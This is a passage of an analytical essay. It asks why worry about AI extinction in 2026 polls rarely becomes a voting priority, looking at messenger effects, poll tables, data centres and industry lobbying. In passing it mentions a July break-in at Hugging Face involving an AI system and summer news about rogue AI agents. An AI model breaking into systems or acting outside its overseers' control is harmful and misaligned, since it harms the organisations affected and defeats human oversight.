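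Neither series separates the effect of the break-in from the effect of the warnings. The Observatory's latest survey came before the September resignations, and Quinnipiac interviewed people after both the break-in and the warnings had been in the news. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction has risen since 2023 among liberals but not conservatives. That pattern looks more like the response to executives in the July focus groups than the response to the incident in August, but it is only a resemblance, and most of the conservatives YouGov polled may never have heard of the incident.

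### Warnings as advertising

The suspicion that AI companies warn of extinction to advertise their products is reasonable when the warnings come from chief executives. Fortune notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public that September. Anthropic also presents itself as the responsible company, so warnings about the danger can give customers a reason to choose it.

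The publicity explanation fits Coxon less well. He denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", which is weak evidence because anyone accused of one would probably deny it. But he also quit his job and accused his employer of acting irresponsibly, which is unlikely to help the company's image. Hubinger kept his job, but according to SmarterArticles he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which a company that sells itself on safety would be unlikely to advertise. The explanation is also harder to apply to the July incident, because Hugging Face was the victim and could have contradicted OpenAI if the story were false.

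The public seems divided on whether AI executives believe their own warnings, and about half of Americans in the Politico poll said they do. But whether they are sincere matters less than either side tends to assume, because an honest researcher can be wrong and a salesman can exaggerate a real danger. Self-selection also weakens insiders' testimony. People who already fear AI are more likely to take a job in alignment, so a warning from the head of an alignment team is less surprising, and less informative, than the same warning from an engineer who joined expecting no trouble.

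### Changing only the messenger

Researchers who want to measure how much the speaker matters have to test the same warning under different names. Most research on AI messages varies something else. Trippenbach and colleagues, for example, varied the harm described in their messages. The Harvard event didn't vary the speaker either, since the audience heard both the arguments and the warning from the same man.

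Georgiadis came a little closer by accident when she showed ten groups of 50 people different news items. Some were testimony, such as a video whose title calls it Musk's last warning and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race. Others were articles from Salon and Vox. According to Otto, the share of people who became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction ranged from 26 to 64 percent, with an average of 40. If the items had all been equally effective, the shares would typically have ranged from about 29 to 51 percent, so the best item probably was more effective than the others. The speaker may not have been the reason, since the items also differed in medium, length and content.

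That 40 percent also suggests that the Observatory's large 10-point rise from a single item would be smaller outside a study. A researcher paid participants to look at the item and questioned them straight afterwards. Outside a study, many people never see the item and others forget it.

Researchers have tested whether the messenger matters, but not for warnings about extinction. In an online experiment about AI's effect on the environment, bad news made people more supportive of regulation and good news made them less so, but whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the news made little difference. Scientists and journalists are both outsiders with no product to sell, so this result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a company head.

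Agreement among many speakers may matter more than who any one speaker is. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments based on the gateway belief model, the theory that people change their other beliefs about an issue once they learn that scientists agree on it. Telling people about a scientific consensus raised their support for AI with social benefits, so testimony can change attitudes to AI. Campaigners can't simply use the same method to warn about extinction, because AI researchers disagree about that risk, and in the AI Impacts polls an honest summary of expert opinion made people less worried.

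Researchers could use Coxon's posts to test whether people's response to a warning about extinction depends on who gives it. Everyone would read the same paragraph, attributed at random to a researcher who has resigned, a chief executive or a professor with no ties to the industry, and would learn afterwards who really wrote it. If people discount warnings as advertising, the chief executive should persuade them least, and the gap should be widest among those who distrust AI companies. Half of each group could also read an account of the July break-in, to test whether a real example makes the speaker matter less.

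## Why worry about AI seldom becomes a political priority

A warning can convince people that AI is dangerous without changing what they want from politicians. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

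### Two points out of 27

Those three percentages are enough to work out the rest.

| Percentage of all voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Don't think so | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7 percent of the voters who thought extinction likely (2 of 27) put AI in their top two issues, hardly more than the roughly 5 percent of other voters who did (4 of 73). If people ranked issues by how much harm they expected, nearly all of the 27 percent who thought extinction likely would have put AI first.

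The exact comparison is uncertain because the published figures are rounded and the 2 points represent only about 60 people. The true overlap could be from 1 to 3 points. At 1 point, about 4 percent of believers and 7 percent of the others would have made AI a priority. At 3 points, it would be 11 percent of believers and 4 percent of the others. Believers may therefore have been somewhat more likely than the others to prioritize AI, or even slightly less likely, but in either case roughly nine in ten left it out of their top two.

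### Where AI ranks

Another poll from the same month had almost the same result. In Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 voters chose the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. One percent put AI first and 3 percent put it second. The total of 4 percent was the same as for taxes and for drug abuse, compared with 46 percent for the cost of living.

AI also ranks low among public concerns in Europe. In Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, people put it below problems such as war and unemployment. Yet only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity, while 57 percent worried about its effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships.

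Lists of issues probably understate how much AI matters to people, because a worry about AI can also be counted under another issue. Someone who fears that AI will take their job may well tick "jobs and the economy". This doesn't apply to worry about extinction, which no other item on Puck's list covers.

AI's rank has been rising. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI came 29th of 39 issues in a ranking by the American polling firm Blue Rose Research, but had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue. It had already passed guns, climate change and abortion, so an issue can rank low and still matter a great deal to many people.

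Polls taken before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 differed widely in how many people chose AI as an issue, partly because some let people choose more issues than others. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear candidates discuss. An AP-NORC survey reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) let people name several issues as important to their vote.

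| How many issues people could choose | When (2026) | AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, in their own words | July | Under 4% | The economy, 29% |
| Two, from Puck's list | June | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| Several | October | 35% | The economy, 85% |

Some of the rise to 35 percent may be due to the summer's news about rogue AI agents rather than the format. AI still ranked far behind health care (69 percent) and the war with Iran (64 percent).

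AI was not a top issue for voters in the 2026 midterm election. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in Gallup's October poll. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues.

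AI ranked much higher in one international survey, in which just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries placed AI development among their top concerns, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). But the question was about the next five years, and people may expect AI to become a serious problem and still want politicians to deal with something else first.

### Why believers rank it low

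Some of the 27 percent probably don't hold the belief firmly, since many people form an opinion about extinction only when a pollster asks. But shallow belief seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, all the firm believers would rank AI highly and the rest would answer like everyone else. Firm believers could then make up at most about half a percent of voters, or 2 percent with the most favourable rounding, which seems too few. Pollsters could test how much shallow belief matters by asking the same voters again a month later and checking whether those who gave the same answer twice rank AI higher.

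Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger will seem theoretical to people until AI affects their own lives. If so, support for action should appear first where AI is already in use. The Argument's poll fits this, because voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares the situation to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls showed that overturning it was unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer once it happened. The comparison applies to job losses, because voters can experience them and then punish politicians, but not to extinction, which would leave no voters. Even personal experience may not be enough to make an issue a priority. Many Americans have lived through floods and heatwaves, yet only 6 percent in Puck's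 poll put the environment and climate change in their top two issues.

People may also see no point in prioritizing something they can't influence. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people saw AI as something that happens to them. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This fits the idea that people feel powerless, but the focus groups were about employment. Nobody has shown that people who expect extinction feel more helpless than people who worry about, say, the national debt.

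A simpler explanation is that AI competes with nearer problems. Someone who can't afford groceries and can pick only two issues may choose the cost of living and the economy, whatever they think about AI. In Puck's poll, abortion, education and gun rights each got 2 percent, though plenty of Americans care strongly about all three, so a low score is normal for most issues when prices are high. New problems can also push older ones down. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who were very concerned about gas prices rose from 34 percent in January to 56 percent in July, after the United States went to war with Iran. By then it had passed the 49 percent who were very concerned about AI's role in the economy.

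Voters also have little reason to base their choice on AI if the candidates don't differ on it. Daniller and colleagues found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 73 percent agreed with one party or the other on economic policy. But parties may instead be neglecting AI because voters rank it low.

Competition from other issues probably explains most of AI's low ranking, because it affects every issue and doesn't require a special theory about AI. It doesn't explain as well why people who expect extinction rank AI almost as low as people who don't. They may see the danger as distant, feel powerless to prevent it, or hold the belief only shallowly. All three explanations seem plausible, and the published polls can't show which is right. Pollsters could start to separate them by asking people who expect extinction when they think the danger will arrive and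 whether government could prevent it, then comparing how people with different answers rank AI.

### The exception of data centres

Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, did become an election issue. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that ended a month before the election, in which 61 percent of voters disliked officials who supported building data centres in their area and only 8 percent liked them for it.

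As a political issue, data centres have almost every advantage that extinction lacks. They are close to people's homes, and local officials can block them. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* adds that many people blame them for higher electricity bills, so candidates could combine data centres and the cost of living in one message. Because data centres have all these advantages at once, the example supports several of the explanations without showing which matters most.

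Opposition to AI data centres is weak evidence of fear of AI itself. In Puck's poll, 62 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community, more than the 57 percent who opposed a nuclear power plant. But 53 percent also opposed a data centre for things like online searches and video, so most of the opposition seems to be to the building rather than to its use for AI.

It is unclear whether data centres changed many votes. In Ohio, where data centres were an issue in the Senate race, CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed them voted for the Democratic winner, Sherrod Brown. But Democrats were already much more hostile to data centres than Republicans were, so many of these voters would have chosen him anyway. Nationally, most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, yet still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

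### Conversations on the street

A volunteer who campaigned in spring 2026 for Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic congressional primary in New York, found voters surprisingly willing to talk about AI risk. The volunteer, who had canvassed for about 160 hours since 2020, normally had to start with whatever the voter cared about and connect it to the candidate. This time the volunteer raised AI directly, and about 90 percent of voters who stopped to talk had the full conversation. The volunteer counted four to eight conversations an hour as persuasive, meaning that the voter seemed at least 15 percent more likely to vote for Bores and took a leaflet or left their name and postcode.

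This counts against the idea that people avoid the subject. It also suggests that AI can matter to voters when a candidate offers them a position on it. But the evidence is one supporter's account of about five volunteer shifts, and the same person judged how persuasive the conversations were. People who stop for a political leaflet are more interested in politics than most, and the conclusions are mainly about college-educated voters.

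The voters may not have been discussing extinction. The volunteer used phrases such as "we could lose control over it" and avoided asking anyone to rank extinction above unemployment. One reader of the account objected that many people would take "losing control" to mean that companies and governments control AI and ordinary people don't. Another person who talks to the public about AI said that people ask about both jobs and an AI takeover but take jobs more seriously.

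Even if every voter had understood the volunteer perfectly, their willingness to discuss AI would be compatible with the 6 percent in The Argument's poll, because the volunteer brought up the subject. Voters who make AI a priority have to think of it on their own in the voting booth.

### Support without salience

A large majority of Americans want rules for AI. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 percent were opposed. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Agreement bias may have raised the 86 percent, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole 77-point lead.

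Most of these supporters give politicians little reason to act. If 6 percent of the public rank AI among their top two issues, they make up at most about one in 14 supporters of safety standards.

Suppose a member of Congress represents 100,000 voters who share the national view, so that 86,000 want AI safety standards. If only one supporter in a hundred would change their vote over the issue, she risks losing 860 votes by opposing the standards. Now suppose she supports them, and AI companies respond by paying for advertisements attacking her record on crime, which turn 3,000 voters against her. She would then lose more votes by supporting the standards than by opposing them, even though 86 percent of her voters want them. The advertisements can work without mentioning AI or persuading anyone that the standards are a bad idea.

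These numbers are invented, but Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues the public ranks low. They point to new super PACs (American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that aim to elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI. Congressional staff also seem to know how low the issue ranks. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, only 6 percent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living.

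When an issue is a low priority for voters, organised groups have more influence over it. Like the industry, campaigners for safety rules can raise money, lobby and send volunteers out for candidates like Bores. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore want to mobilise particular groups rather than the whole public, mostly with messages about jobs and children, since extinction did worst in their message test. They used the five-country survey to divide people into 20 groups and chose five that were readier to take civic action and either more worried about AI or more exposed to it at work. One of these, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", would number about 20 million people across the five countries.

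A minority of that size could make up for a lot of indifference elsewhere. But the researchers chose the groups partly because their members said they were politically active, so the survey can't show that these people would act on AI specifically. Many of them may already be spending their free time on another cause.
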